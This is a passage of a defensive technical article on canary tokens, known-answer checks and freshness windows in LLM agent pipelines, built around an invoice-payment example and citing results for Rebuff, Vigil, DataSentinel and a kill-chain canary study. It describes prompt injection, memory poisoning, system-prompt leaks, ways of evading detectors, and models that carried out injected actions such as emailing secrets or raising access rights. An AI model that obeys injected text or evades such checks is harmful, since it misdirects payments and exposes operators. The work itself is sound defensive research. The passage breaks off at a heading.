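# Canary Tokens and Freshness Windows as Detection Controls in AI Agent Pipelines

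## Agent pipelines, planted text and reused text

A canary token, or canary, is a unique string that a defender plants in a document or prompt. If the string appears somewhere else, it shows that the surrounding text was carried there. A freshness window is the maximum age at which a system accepts an input, an approval or a stored note. Both ideas predate language models. Canaries come from decoy records and files used to expose intruders, and freshness windows come from the timestamps and one-time numbers used in network protocols. In a system of AI agents, canaries address text that somebody may have planted, while freshness windows address genuine text that arrives too late or in the wrong task.

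An agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, such as ones that read a page or send an email. Before each step, the program assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model receives: instructions, documents, tool results and memory. When one agent's output becomes another agent's input, the two form a pipeline. Much of the text in a pipeline is untrusted content, meaning someone other than the operator or the user could have written or altered it.

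### One invoice, two agents

Consider a wholesaler that buys from several hundred suppliers. A reader agent fetches supplier documents from a web portal and writes a short summary of each to a shared memory. A payments agent reads the memory and either sends a report to the purchasing manager or pays the supplier. An invoice for 4,800 euros takes the following path:

1. The supplier uploads the invoice as a PDF. Text enters the pipeline here, and anyone who controls the supplier's portal account can choose the wording.
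2. The reader agent calls a fetch tool, which turns the PDF into plain text. This is a first rewriting: layout and embedded code usually vanish, and text that a human reader could not see may become ordinary text.
3. The program places the extracted text in the reader agent's context, next to the operator's instructions.
4. The model rewrites two pages as three sentences, with the supplier's name, the amount, the bank account and the due date.
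5. The agent stores the summary in memory, where it may stay for months. Unless the program also records the source and the date, the entry has neither.
6. The payments agent retrieves the entry into its own context. More text enters at this point, such as the manager's approval and the result of a bank-details lookup.
7. The model calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number, and money leaves the company.

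The payments agent reads the company's own memory entry, which contains text supplied by a stranger, and never opens the invoice itself. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) explains that hostile text can enter through channels such as web pages, email, retrieved documents, tool output and messages between agents, and lists the tool and agent channels among the least monitored.

### Instructions and data in one stream

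At step 3, the model does not firmly separate the operator's instructions from the invoice. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in an agent's input for the model to follow as an instruction. The injection is indirect when it arrives through a document, page or tool result. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that calls for approval, and the model follows the line instead of just assessing it.

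Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the developer fixes the command beforehand and passes the user's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. He thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully remove the weakness, and he advises them to limit the damage a model can do when an injection succeeds.

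Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the same observation into a theorem. A model converts every token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a given token has the same embedding in the operator's instructions as in the invoice. Suppose that an ideal classifier has to tell from such numbers whether a piece of text came from a trusted source, and that trusted and untrusted pieces are equally common. Its lowest possible error rate is

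P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the numbers for trusted text and for untrusted text differ in their distribution. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. At TV = 0.9 the best possible classifier still errs in 5% of cases, and the error reaches zero only where there is no overlap.

The rest of the proof starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different positions in its context. Through attention, untrusted text enters the same computation that decides whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. Those decisions should stay the same when an attacker encodes the same content differently, but the possible encodings are endless and finite training cannot cover them all. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee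 perfect separation.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the embeddings of trusted and untrusted text overlap. This is obvious for single tokens, but deeper in the model a token's numbers also reflect the surrounding text, and there the preprint assumes the overlap without proving it. The theorem also rules out only guaranteed protection, not defences that rarely fail. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes a similar argument without relying on embeddings. It argues that if a learned filter judges text by its content alone, an attacker who can write any content has some chance of passing off data as a command, unless a trusted component outside the model records where the text came from.

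Practical experience fits these arguments. Developers often put markers around untrusted text or warn the model not to follow instructions in it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such measures as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. More training is not a reliable fix either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may consist of one attack repeated many times.

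The theorem does not cover external policy engines, programs that decide on tool calls independently of the model's internal state. Code that searches for a canary or compares two dates also runs outside the model, so an injected instruction cannot change how it works. However, an attacker may still be able to remove the canary or falsify a date.

### What an attacker writes and what merely comes back

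In context poisoning, an attacker plants false or harmful material in the documents, memory or tool results an agent relies on. This can do harm even if the material contains no instructions. For example, if an otherwise ordinary invoice contains a false account number, the reader agent copies the number into its summary and the payments agent pays into that account, even though both agents are following the operator's instructions exactly.

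Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat entry into the context as the first of seven stages of an attack, and the poisoning of memory or retrieved documents as the stage at which the attack becomes lasting. They analysed 36 studies and incidents. Their abstract counts at least 21 attacks that pass through four or more stages, while their introduction gives at least fifteen against production systems, so the exact figure is unclear. One poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it, at no extra effort for the attacker. Poisoned memory is still mainly something that researchers demonstrate, according to an expert in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*

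Genuine text can cause the same loss. Suppose the manager approved a payment of 4,800 euros in March, and a copy of the approval reaches the payments agent in June, when an unchecked invoice for the same sum is waiting. This is a replay, which means that a genuine, unaltered message or result arrives again at a time or in a task for which it is not valid. An attacker may cause a replay on purpose, but a program that repeats a request after a network failure can cause one by accident. A digital signature on the approval does not prevent this by itself, because the signature is still valid in June.

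Text can become stale even if it is delivered only once. If the supplier closes its bank account in May, the summary from January still contains the old account number. A search for tampering will find nothing, because nobody has altered the entry.

The operator can use a canary to check whether the pipeline used a document. If the operator's code adds a unique string to the invoice at step 2, and the string turns up in the payments agent's context at step 6, text from the invoice got that far. This matters because, as McHugh points out, a planted document has no effect if the system never retrieves it. The operator can use a freshness window to decide whether an approval or a memory entry is recent enough to count.

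Neither canary tokens nor freshness windows establish whether text is true. If an attacker uploads a new invoice with a false account number, the canary shows that its text reached the payments agent and the invoice passes the freshness check, but the money can still go to the wrong account. A short window will also reject a two-year-old price list even if every line is still correct.

### From honeytokens to document canaries

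In February 2003, on a mailing list about intrusion detection, Augusto Paes de Barros proposed the name "honeytokens" for information that should not be moving over a network, so that finding it there means something is wrong. Spitzner (2003), in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, replied the same day with a design in which a network sensor searches for a long random-looking "tracking number" placed inside a Word document with a title such as "payroll". That July, Symantec (2003) published an article that defined a honeytoken as a honeypot that is not a computer. A honeypot is a decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. In the article's best-known example, a hospital adds a record for an invented patient named John F. Kennedy to its database, and any employee who opens the record is probably violating patients' privacy. The practice is much older than the word, and the article mentions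 mapmakers who insert bogus towns to catch copyists, and Cliff Stoll, who planted files to track a German hacker.

Yuill, Zappe and colleagues (2004), in *Honeyfiles*, automated the alarm. Users of a file server could mark any file as bait, and the server emailed them whenever somebody opened it. Because the alarm ran on the server, an intruder who had taken over a user's workstation could not reach it from there. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, built decoys with overlapping traps: fake credentials, hidden markers for network sensors, and beacons, which contact a remote server when somebody opens the document. They posted login details for decoy machines in web forums and chat channels, and 20 visitors arrived in the first week. Five set off an alarm through the planted credentials. That share is hard to interpret because an unknown number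 of the visitors were just curious.

The beacons were tested separately, in very few trials. Word beacons reported back in four of five trials with Microsoft Word on Windows XP, but did not report back in the one trial with Google Docs or the one with OpenOffice. The same dependence on the application persists in Canarytokens, digital tripwires from the security company Thinkst. The *MS Word Token* is a document that triggers an alert when somebody opens it in Microsoft Office. Thinkst's help page for Canary adds that such documents rely on network requests and are most reliable where the defender controls the installed applications and the internet access.

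In the purchasing pipeline, a document designed to send a request when opened in Word would probably never send it, because the fetch tool at step 2 extracts the plain text without opening Word. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness for AI services generally, which typically remove macros and other active content from the files they take in. Defenders can still use the simplest part of the 2003 design, which is to put a string in the text itself and have their own code search for it.

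### Why an alert is not enough

Honeytokens are a detection control. According to the Symantec article, they are not meant to prevent attacks, and a defender will usually need other tools to establish what an alert means. Bowen and colleagues argue for detection because prevention sometimes fails. The same argument applies to agent pipelines if a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

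The detector in the purchasing pipeline misses an event when the model's summary keeps the false account number but drops the canary. It raises a false alarm when a report quotes the invoice, including the canary, for a legitimate reason. Yuill and colleagues expected few false alarms from honeyfiles because the files' owners would seldom open them and would recognise the alert when they did.

A canary in a real invoice lacks that advantage. Nobody at the hospital has a legitimate reason to look up the invented patient, but the reader agent's job is to read invoices and pass on their contents, so the canary will routinely appear downstream. The operator has to decide in advance where the string may appear. For example, it is normal in the memory entry for that supplier, but the operator should investigate if it appears in an email to a different supplier.

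Even a correct alert may come too late. If the payment goes out at 14:02 and an employee reads the alert at 14:20, the canary has produced useful evidence but hasn't protected the money, so a separate control must be able to hold the payment. David C recommends deterministic safeguards, which are fixed rules in ordinary code that constrain what the system can do. The wholesaler could let the payment tool accept only bank accounts that an employee has verified by telephone. David C also recommends monitoring, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed tool calls may reveal them early.

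He also endorses the principle that an LLM that processes text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. In the purchasing pipeline, taking the payment tool away from the reader agent is easy, but the payments agent also processes the supplier's text, which reaches it through memory. Applied consistently, the principle would bar the payments agent from paying based on that text alone.

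The operator could instead connect the canary check to the payment tool, so that any match in the wrong place blocks the transfer. This makes the canary a preventive control, but it makes false alarms more disruptive, because a badly chosen string that also occurs in ordinary correspondence would hold up legitimate payments.

A freshness check can be used for detection or prevention. If the code only logs the age of an approval, it is detection. To prevent a payment, the check must run between the model's decision and the tool, and refuse the payment when the approval is older than the window. If the program only adds the approval's age to the context and leaves the judgement to the model, the payment can still go through.

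## Secret strings in the prompt as leak alarms and input tests

The simplest place for a canary is the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. It comes at the start of the context and describes the model's task and tools. In a prompt leak, an attacker gets the model to reveal the system prompt. A competitor could use the leaked text to copy the application, and an attacker could use it to plan a further attack on the tools. A leak canary is a canary in the system prompt. If it appears in an output, the prompt has leaked.

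An operator can also use a secret string to test an incoming document before the agent reads it. This test, called a known-answer check, raises an alarm when the string is missing.

### How Rebuff and Vigil plant and search for a canary

Two open-source tools, Rebuff and Vigil, provide leak canaries as ready-made functions. Pienaar and Anver (2023) introduced the first of them in *Rebuff*, a guest post on the blog of LangChain, which makes a library for building LLM applications. They define a canary word as a unique word or phrase in the prompt that should never appear in the output. If the wholesaler from the previous section wanted to protect the reader agent's system prompt, the procedure would be as follows:

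1. The operator's code generates a random string, which by default has 8 characters in Rebuff and 16 in Vigil.
2. The code puts the string in front of the system prompt, between fixed marker characters.
3. The model receives the marked prompt together with the invoice and writes its output.
4. The code searches the output for the string.
5. If the code finds the string, it logs the event, withholds the output, or does both.

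The strings are hexadecimal, so each character has 16 possible values. Even an 8-character string has about 4.3 billion possibilities, so ordinary text will almost never contain the right one by chance. A match therefore nearly always means the model copied the string from its prompt, which the reader agent has no reason to do in normal work.

Both tools leave step 5 to the developer. According to *Vigil*'s documentation, its check function returns "True" if it finds a canary, and *Rebuff*'s sample code prints a warning to take corrective action. The examples for both tools search the model's written response. But an agent also makes tool calls, and it could email the system prompt to a stranger while its final response looks normal. To catch this, the operator's code would have to run the same search on the contents of every tool call before the tool runs.

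After a match, Rebuff can also store an embedding of the input in a database of known attacks to help it recognise similar inputs later. This works best when the attacker is the user. The sample code passes the user's input to the leak check, so if the injection came from an invoice, the unchanged code would store the purchasing manager's request for a summary as an attack instead of the invoice. Rebuff might then flag the manager's next request for a summary.

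Rebuff's project page calls it a prototype that cannot provide complete protection, and Vigil's documentation describes the software as experimental.

Pienaar and Anver demonstrate the leak check with a test input that asks the model for the random string itself. This shows that the search finds the string once it is in the output, but not whether a model that reveals its instructions will also include the string.

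### Leaks that leave the canary behind

Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*. They built an agent that answers questions about stored documents, with tools for listing and reading them and for saving messages. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and had a system prompt of only a few lines.

Gakh and Bahsi then wrote prompts to make the agent reveal those lines. The prompts fell into 11 classes, ranging from plain requests to combinations of up to four known techniques, and some used altered spelling. They discarded prompts that did not work reliably and kept 1,000 successful ones in each class, or 11,000 in total. They added 1,000 harmless requests to measure false alarms. They had already confirmed that the 11,000 prompts caused leaks, so a low detection rate cannot mean that the attacks failed.

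In their default settings, the canary checks detected almost no leaks. Vigil's check detected none in any class. For Rebuff, the paper's text also reports zero detections, but its results table gives a detection rate of 0.01 in four of the 11 classes, or about ten leaks in a thousand.

Gakh and Bahsi found that the agent revealed its instructions without the canary. They suppose that the model did not treat the canary as part of its instructions, and so omitted it when asked for them. A random string before the first sentence does not look like an instruction, and a model that rewrites or selects from its prompt can easily leave it out.

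Gakh and Bahsi tried two changes. They first moved the canary into the system prompt, between the second and third sentences. Vigil's check still detected nothing. After some manual experiments, they concluded that the model mistook Vigil's marker characters for code comment delimiters and therefore skipped the string between them. With Rebuff, the moved canary appeared for several samples, but they still judged the check very ineffective. The comment explanation is uncertain, because Rebuff's marker characters resemble HTML comment delimiters at least as closely as Vigil's do, yet only Rebuff's canary ever appeared.

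For the second change, Gakh and Bahsi added a line to the end of the system prompt in the Rebuff version, telling the model that the string was a secret and to include it only if someone asked for its instructions. The detection rate rose sharply, to between 0.41 and 0.94 depending on the class.

| Check | Where the canary stood | Share of leaks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Vigil, default | Before the system prompt | 0.00 in all 11 classes |
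| Vigil, moved | Between two sentences of the prompt | 0.00 in all 11 classes |
| Rebuff, default | Before the system prompt | 0.00 in seven classes, 0.01 in four |
| Rebuff, moved | Between two sentences of the prompt | Several samples, no rate given |
| Rebuff, with an instruction about the canary | In an added last line | 0.41 to 0.94 |

The classes are all the same size, so the last version detected 72% of the leaks overall and missed more than a quarter. It did worst on plain requests for the system prompt, detecting 41%, and on plain requests in altered spelling, detecting 42%. It detected at least 72% in every class that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions. This is somewhat surprising, because the line about the canary is itself an earlier instruction that the model could also have ignored.

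The line added in the improved version requires the model to follow an instruction from the operator while an attacker is trying to make it do something else. In the original design, the model only has to copy the string along with the text around it. Gakh and Bahsi wrote their samples to extract the system prompt, without trying to keep the canary out of the answer. An attacker who expected a canary might try to keep it out, and Gakh and Bahsi's detection rates do not cover that case.

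They do not give a false-alarm rate for the canary check alone, but for the improved version it can be at most 1.6%. They combined that version with scanners from both tools so that any canary match raised an alarm, and this combination flagged 16 of the 1,000 harmless requests.

Other detectors did much better than the default canaries on the same samples. Vigil as a whole detected 83.8% of the leaks with no false alarms. All of these detections came from scanners that examine the incoming prompt, for example by comparing it with known attacks. Rebuff as a whole, with the improved canary check, detected 98.1% and flagged 3.4% of the harmless requests. Gakh and Bahsi based the attacks on techniques that were already public, which probably helped the scanners.

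Instead of using a canary, an operator could search each output for passages from the system prompt. Gakh and Bahsi point out that this works even when the model leaves the canary out. It takes more computation because the code has to compare two texts that may each be 3,000 characters or longer. Both methods fail if the attacker gets the model to encode or rearrange the prompt before printing it.

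The detection rates apply to one short system prompt and one model that is now old. About 2% of Gakh and Bahsi's 11,000 samples succeeded against GPT-4o, and about 19% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those runs measured only whether the attacks worked, so they don't show whether a newer model would repeat a canary. The wholesaler could test its own agent by making it reveal its system prompt in a test environment and checking whether the canary appears. It would need to repeat the test after any change to the model or prompt, since the evaluation shows that one line of text can greatly change the results.

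### Attacks that do not need the system prompt

Even if the model always repeated the canary, the check would detect only attacks that reveal the prompt, and an agent can obey an injected instruction without revealing it. In an example from Pienaar and Anver's post, an application turns users' questions into database queries. A user asks for the ten users with the most points and adds a database command to the request. The model copies the command into its query, and the database returns usernames and passwords as well. A search for the canary misses this attack because the query contains nothing from the system prompt. Pienaar and Anver advise developers to treat every model output as untrusted and to limit the damage, for instance by letting the model fill in only certain parts of a fixed query.

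The same thing can happen in the purchasing pipeline. An invoice could contain a hidden instruction to report a different bank account. The leak check would pass the reader agent's summary because the summary contains no canary, and the payments agent would send the money to the attacker.

A match shows that the model repeated part of its prompt, but the operator still has to find out why. The cause could be an invoice containing malicious instructions, a curious employee or a harmless question about what the agent can do. Vigil makes the search easier by generating a new string for each conversation. If the operator records which string belongs to which conversation, a canary found in a stored summary weeks later will identify the conversation where the leak happened.

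Vigil's documentation also describes using canaries to detect goal hijacking, in which an attacker replaces the agent's task with another one. Vigil has an option that makes the model include the canary in every response, so a missing canary suggests that the model has stopped following the system prompt. Gakh and Bahsi did not test this mode. It can miss an attack, because a model could follow the injected instruction and still include the canary.

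### How a known-answer check works

A known-answer check also treats a missing string as the warning sign, but it gives the string to a separate model before the agent reads the document. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima. The operator's code generates a random string, called the secret key. It then sends a detection model a short instruction to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, with the untrusted text placed after it. The code checks only whether the answer contains the key, and doesn't ask the model to judge the text.

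In the purchasing pipeline, the check would come between steps 2 and 3, after the fetch tool extracts the invoice text and before that text enters the reader agent's context. If the invoice is harmless, the detection model should answer with the key. If the invoice contains an injected instruction, the model may follow it instead of answering with the key, and the missing key then reveals the injection. The detection model needs no tools or memory access, so it can follow the attacker's instruction without causing harm.

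DataSentinel is an improved version of this check. Liu and colleagues write its detection rule as follows:

DataSentinel(x) = contaminated if k ∉ g(s ‖ x), and clean otherwise

Here x is the untrusted text, k is the secret key, s is the instruction to repeat the key, and g is the detection model. The sign ‖ stands for joining two texts, and k ∉ g(s ‖ x) means that the key does not appear in the model's answer. In the experiments, the key was seven characters long. Liu and colleagues assume that an attacker may know everything about the detector except the key.

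This indirect method can raise fewer false alarms than asking a model whether a text contains injected instructions. When Liu and colleagues put that question to Mistral-7B, a small open model, it flagged at least 89% of the clean texts in each of seven tasks. In a plain known-answer check, the same model flagged at most 10% of them.

### Training a model to be distracted

Developers normally want a model that ignores injected instructions. In a known-answer check, such a model is a poor detector because it returns the key even when the document contains an attack. The operator's code then classifies the document as clean and passes it on.

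This would be harmless if the agent's own model also ignored the injected instruction. Liu and colleagues tested this with two models that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection, using each as both the detector and the working model. The check missed 99% of the contaminated texts with one model and 95% with the other. Of the missed texts, 5% and 4% respectively still made the working model carry out the injected task. The two calls can have different results because the model receives the injected instruction alongside a different request each time. It may resist the injection when its only task is to repeat seven characters, but follow it when it has to analyse the text.

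Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model to be more vulnerable than usual. In simplified form, the training looks for the model g that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

β · L(clean) − L(contaminated)

L is the average loss, which grows as the correct key becomes less likely in the model's answer. Training lowers L for clean texts, so that the model returns the key, and raises it for contaminated texts, so that the model fails to return it. The factor β sets the balance between false alarms and missed attacks, and Liu and colleagues set it to 1.

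In each round of training, a simulated attacker adjusts the contaminated texts so that the detection model returns the key while the working model still carries out the injected task. The detection model then trains on the adjusted texts. Liu and colleagues found that three rounds were enough. Training took about three hours on a single graphics processor, which they estimate would cost 90 cents to rent.

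Training with the simulated attacker made the detector harder to evade. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the simulated attacker and tested both versions on texts they had optimised to evade detection. On all but one task, the version without the simulated attacker missed between 16% and 43% of these texts, while the full version missed at most 6%. Both versions did badly on the remaining task.

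### Error rates and cost

The main evaluation used seven language tasks, such as summarising text, correcting grammar or detecting spam. Each served as both the intended task and the task the attacker tried to substitute. With nine existing attacks, this produced 35,700 contaminated texts, which Liu and colleagues compared with 100 clean texts for each task.

DataSentinel wrongly flagged one of the 700 clean texts. In most tests it missed none of the contaminated texts, and in the others it missed at most 7%. The plain known-answer check, which used Mistral-7B without special training, wrongly flagged 52 of the same 700 clean texts. Against one of the strongest attacks, it missed up to 21% of contaminated texts, depending on the task the attacker wanted the model to perform.

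These results may not carry over to an agent that reads invoices, because the clean texts were mostly short, such as text messages and sentences from film reviews, and look very different from an extracted invoice. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors for agents, found that a change of format alone can alter the number of false alarms. It recommends that developers measure false alarms on their own agent's tool outputs and work out how many tasks these would block. It also advises them to check whether a detector was trained on data similar to the test data. This is a minor concern for DataSentinel, because only one of the seven tasks used texts from the same collection as its training data, and the results for the other six were just as good.

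Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may raise a false alarm when a text contains harmless instructions, such as a chatbot user's directions for handling some data. Invoices could cause the same problem, because many ask the customer to quote a reference number or pay by a certain date. If the detection model reacts to such requests, the check could hold up a large share of the supplier's ordinary documents. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the detector more context, such as the chat history, to reduce these errors.

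The check requires one extra model call for every text. In the experiments this call took 1.6 seconds on average, while the working model took 15.3 seconds to process a task, so the check added about 10% to the running time. A smaller detection model with about one billion parameters took 0.7 seconds and was almost as accurate. The percentage increase would be larger with a faster working model or more texts to check. If the payments agent reads a memory entry, an approval and the result of a bank-details lookup, and the operator checks each one separately, the three calls take almost five seconds.

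### Inputs that return the key

DataSentinel was much less reliable when the attacker's task was the same as the intended one. In one test, where both tasks were to judge whether a text was positive or negative, Liu and colleagues got 87% of the attacks past the detector using texts they had optimised against it. When the tasks match, an attacker can make the model give the wrong answer by altering the data, without inserting a new instruction.

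The same applies to the previous section's invoice, which is ordinary except for a false account number. It contains no instruction that could distract the detection model, so the model will probably return the key.

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that injected instructions can also pass a known-answer check when they are written with it in mind, with detection rates as low as 1.5%. The wholesaler could reasonably hold an invoice for review when the key is missing, but it should not release a payment just because the key came back.

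## Canaries planted in documents and followed through the pipeline

An invoice that passes the known-answer check enters the reader agent's context, and its contents then move on as summaries, memory entries and tool arguments. To track them, the operator's code adds a unique string, called a document canary, to each document on arrival and searches for that string wherever an agent passes text on.

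A leak canary marks the operator's own system prompt, so the operator already knows where the leaked text came from. Documents come from several hundred suppliers, and a match helps only if the operator can tell whose document it was. Each document therefore needs its own string, and the operator needs a registry, a table of which string belongs to which source. Raz and colleagues apply the same principle to the canary files they propose for an organisation's shared drives, giving each file its own identifier.

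### Planting and matching the strings

The code should search tool arguments for the canary, as with leak canaries. It should also search memory writes, because an entry can influence tasks months later, and messages between agents, because the receiving agent may have more powerful tools.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a detector that plants fake credentials in a model's context and searches the model's output for them. The detector does not search tool arguments, but the paper calls this an important extension because agents often use credentials there and not in their written answers. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) presents a benchmark that searches more widely. It hides fake credentials in an agent's working files, scans nine output channels for them, and records the session in which each string first appears.

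For the wholesaler, the procedure could look like this:

```
when a document arrives:
    text = extract_text(document)
    delete anything in text that has the form of a canary
    canary = "DOC-" + 32 random hexadecimal digits
    registry[canary] = source, document number, time, allowed places
    pass on text + canary

before a memory write, a message to another agent or a tool call:
    for each canary in the text about to move:
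        entry = registry[canary]
        log canary, entry and destination
        if destination is not among the allowed places:
            hold the text and alert the operator
```

The code adds the canary after extraction because an extraction tool may output different text from what a person sees in the file. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) tested 21 kinds of such divergence in Office documents. Without the deletion step, a supplier who had learned another supplier's canary could copy it into an invoice, and the resulting alert would point to the wrong company.

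Suppose the 4,800-euro invoice comes from supplier 117. The procedure then runs alongside the seven steps of the purchasing pipeline:

1. At step 2, the code extracts the text, creates a canary and registers it to supplier 117. The allowed places are that supplier's memory entry, the payments agent's context and reports to the purchasing manager.
2. At step 5, the reader agent stores its summary. If the summary contains the canary, the code logs that the invoice has reached memory and lets the write go ahead.
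3. At step 6, the payments agent retrieves the entry. The two agents communicate through the shared memory, so the code treats this retrieval as a message and logs a second match.
4. At step 7, the payments agent calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number. Neither field has room for a canary, so the search finds nothing.

If the payments agent instead tries to send supplier 305 an email containing supplier 117's canary, the code finds the canary in a forbidden place and holds the email.

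The last step of the list shows that the most damaging action in this pipeline leaves no canary in the tool arguments, even if the account number came straight from the invoice. The code can partly make up for this by recording every canary that enters the payments agent's context during the task and storing that list with each payment. If a payment turns out to have gone to the wrong account, an investigator can use the list to see which documents the agent had in its context, but not which of them supplied the account number.

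An operator also has to decide how much text one canary should cover. If the memory system stores a long contract in separate pieces, a canary at the end of the contract marks only the last piece, so each piece needs its own. A summary of three invoices should contain three canaries, and an alert on that summary will list three possible sources.

### How long the string should be

If two documents receive the same string, a match points to both. When the code draws a random string for each of n documents from N equally likely values, the expected number of pairs that share a string is

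E = n(n − 1) / 2N

Eight hexadecimal digits give N = 2^32, or about 4.3 billion possible strings. 100,000 documents form about 5.0 billion pairs, so the expected number of colliding pairs, E, is about 1.2, and the probability of at least one collision is about 69%. The probability is this high, even with 43,000 possible strings for every document, because each document can collide with any of the others.

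| Random part of the string | Possible values | Expected colliding pairs among 100,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 letters or digits | 2.2 × 10^9 | 2.3 |
| 8 hexadecimal digits | 4.3 × 10^9 | 1.2 |
| 16 hexadecimal digits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2.7 × 10^−10 |
| 32 hexadecimal digits (128 bits) | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.5 × 10^−29 |

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* uses the six-character version, which does no harm there because each task needs only a few canaries. Vigil's default of sixteen digits for leak canaries would already be enough for the wholesaler.

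A registry could also reject duplicates and draw again, which would make even eight-digit canaries unique. But they could still match unrelated text, because business documents contain order numbers and file identifiers, some of which are also eight hexadecimal digits. With 100,000 registered canaries, a random eight-digit hexadecimal string has a one in 43,000 chance of matching one of them, so a million such strings would produce about 23 false matches. A fixed prefix such as "DOC-" would prevent nearly all of these. At 128 bits, accidental matches and successful guesses are both unlikely enough to ignore, and separate machines can issue canaries without coordinating.

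### An attack with a string inside it

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) used canary strings to find the point in a pipeline where an injection attack stops. Many tests report only the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's intended action occurs. A rate of zero could mean that the agent that wrote the summary left the attack out, or that it passed the attack on and the next agent refused to follow it. An operator who wants to replace one of the two agents needs to know which one stopped the attack.

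The test pipeline resembled the wholesaler's. Agent A read a source and wrote a summary to a shared memory, and Agent B read the summary and sent a report by email. Some scenarios used a single agent for the whole task. Wang placed a canary with eight random hexadecimal digits inside the attack text, which aimed to make the agent take an unauthorised action such as emailing the canary to an outside address. A logging program searched every tool result and tool argument for the canary and recorded the furthest of four stages that it reached:

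- **Exposed:** the canary appears in a tool result, so an agent has received the attack.
- **Persisted:** an agent writes the canary to memory.
- **Relayed:** Agent B reads the canary from memory.
- **Executed:** the canary appears in an argument of an outbound tool, such as the email tool.

Wang carried out 764 runs with text sources in March 2026. Of these, 428 contained an attack and no defence, 80 contained an attack and a defence, and 256 were clean runs for comparison. Further runs with PDF files and audio brought the total to 950. The five models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek Chat v3, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic.

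In the two-agent scenario, Agent A read a web page that contained the attack. The canary reached the four stages in the following shares of runs:

| Model | Runs | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
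| Claude Sonnet | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the differences between models arose at the memory write. In 40 runs with the two Claude models, the canary never entered memory, and Agent B received an accurate summary without the attack. Whenever the canary entered memory, it reached the final stage. Wang therefore recommends that operators take particular care in choosing the model that writes to shared memory, since a good filter there protects every agent that reads the entry later.

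*Bad Memory* (2026), which tested two agent systems with four models, found that a model can refuse an injected instruction but still leave the text in memory, where a later session or a weaker model may follow it. A test that records only the final action would count such a run as safe.

### One model, two input channels

The other scenarios had different entry points. In one, the attack was already in a memory entry when the session began. In another, it arrived in the result of a web or database call, next to legitimate text. The last one tried to make the agent raise its own access rights before it acted. The number of successful attacks depended heavily on the entry point:

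| Scenario | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack already in memory | 12 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Attack in a tool result | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Two agents with shared memory | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Attempt to raise access rights | 0 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 1 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

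DeepSeek never carried out the attack when it was already in memory and always did when it came in a tool result. An operator who tested only one of these channels would have judged the model either completely safe or completely unsafe. Wang suggests that DeepSeek gives more weight to live tool results than to stored records, but adds that outside observation cannot confirm this.

The two-agent results make that explanation doubtful, because the attack also passes through memory before Agent B reads it, and DeepSeek carried it out every time. Perhaps the model responds differently to a record that another agent has just written than to one that was there at the start, or perhaps the wording made the difference.

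The difference between 0 of 24 and 8 of 8 is far too large to be due to chance, and the 24 runs came from three batches over 17 days. But Wang set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each token, to zero, so repeated runs of one scenario tend to come out alike. Twenty-four repetitions of a scenario are good evidence about that scenario but much weaker evidence about other attacks on the same channel.

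The last row has almost no successes, which Wang attributes to the attack being openly hostile and needing two steps. The low count probably has little to do with resistance.

### Defences that did not stop the attack

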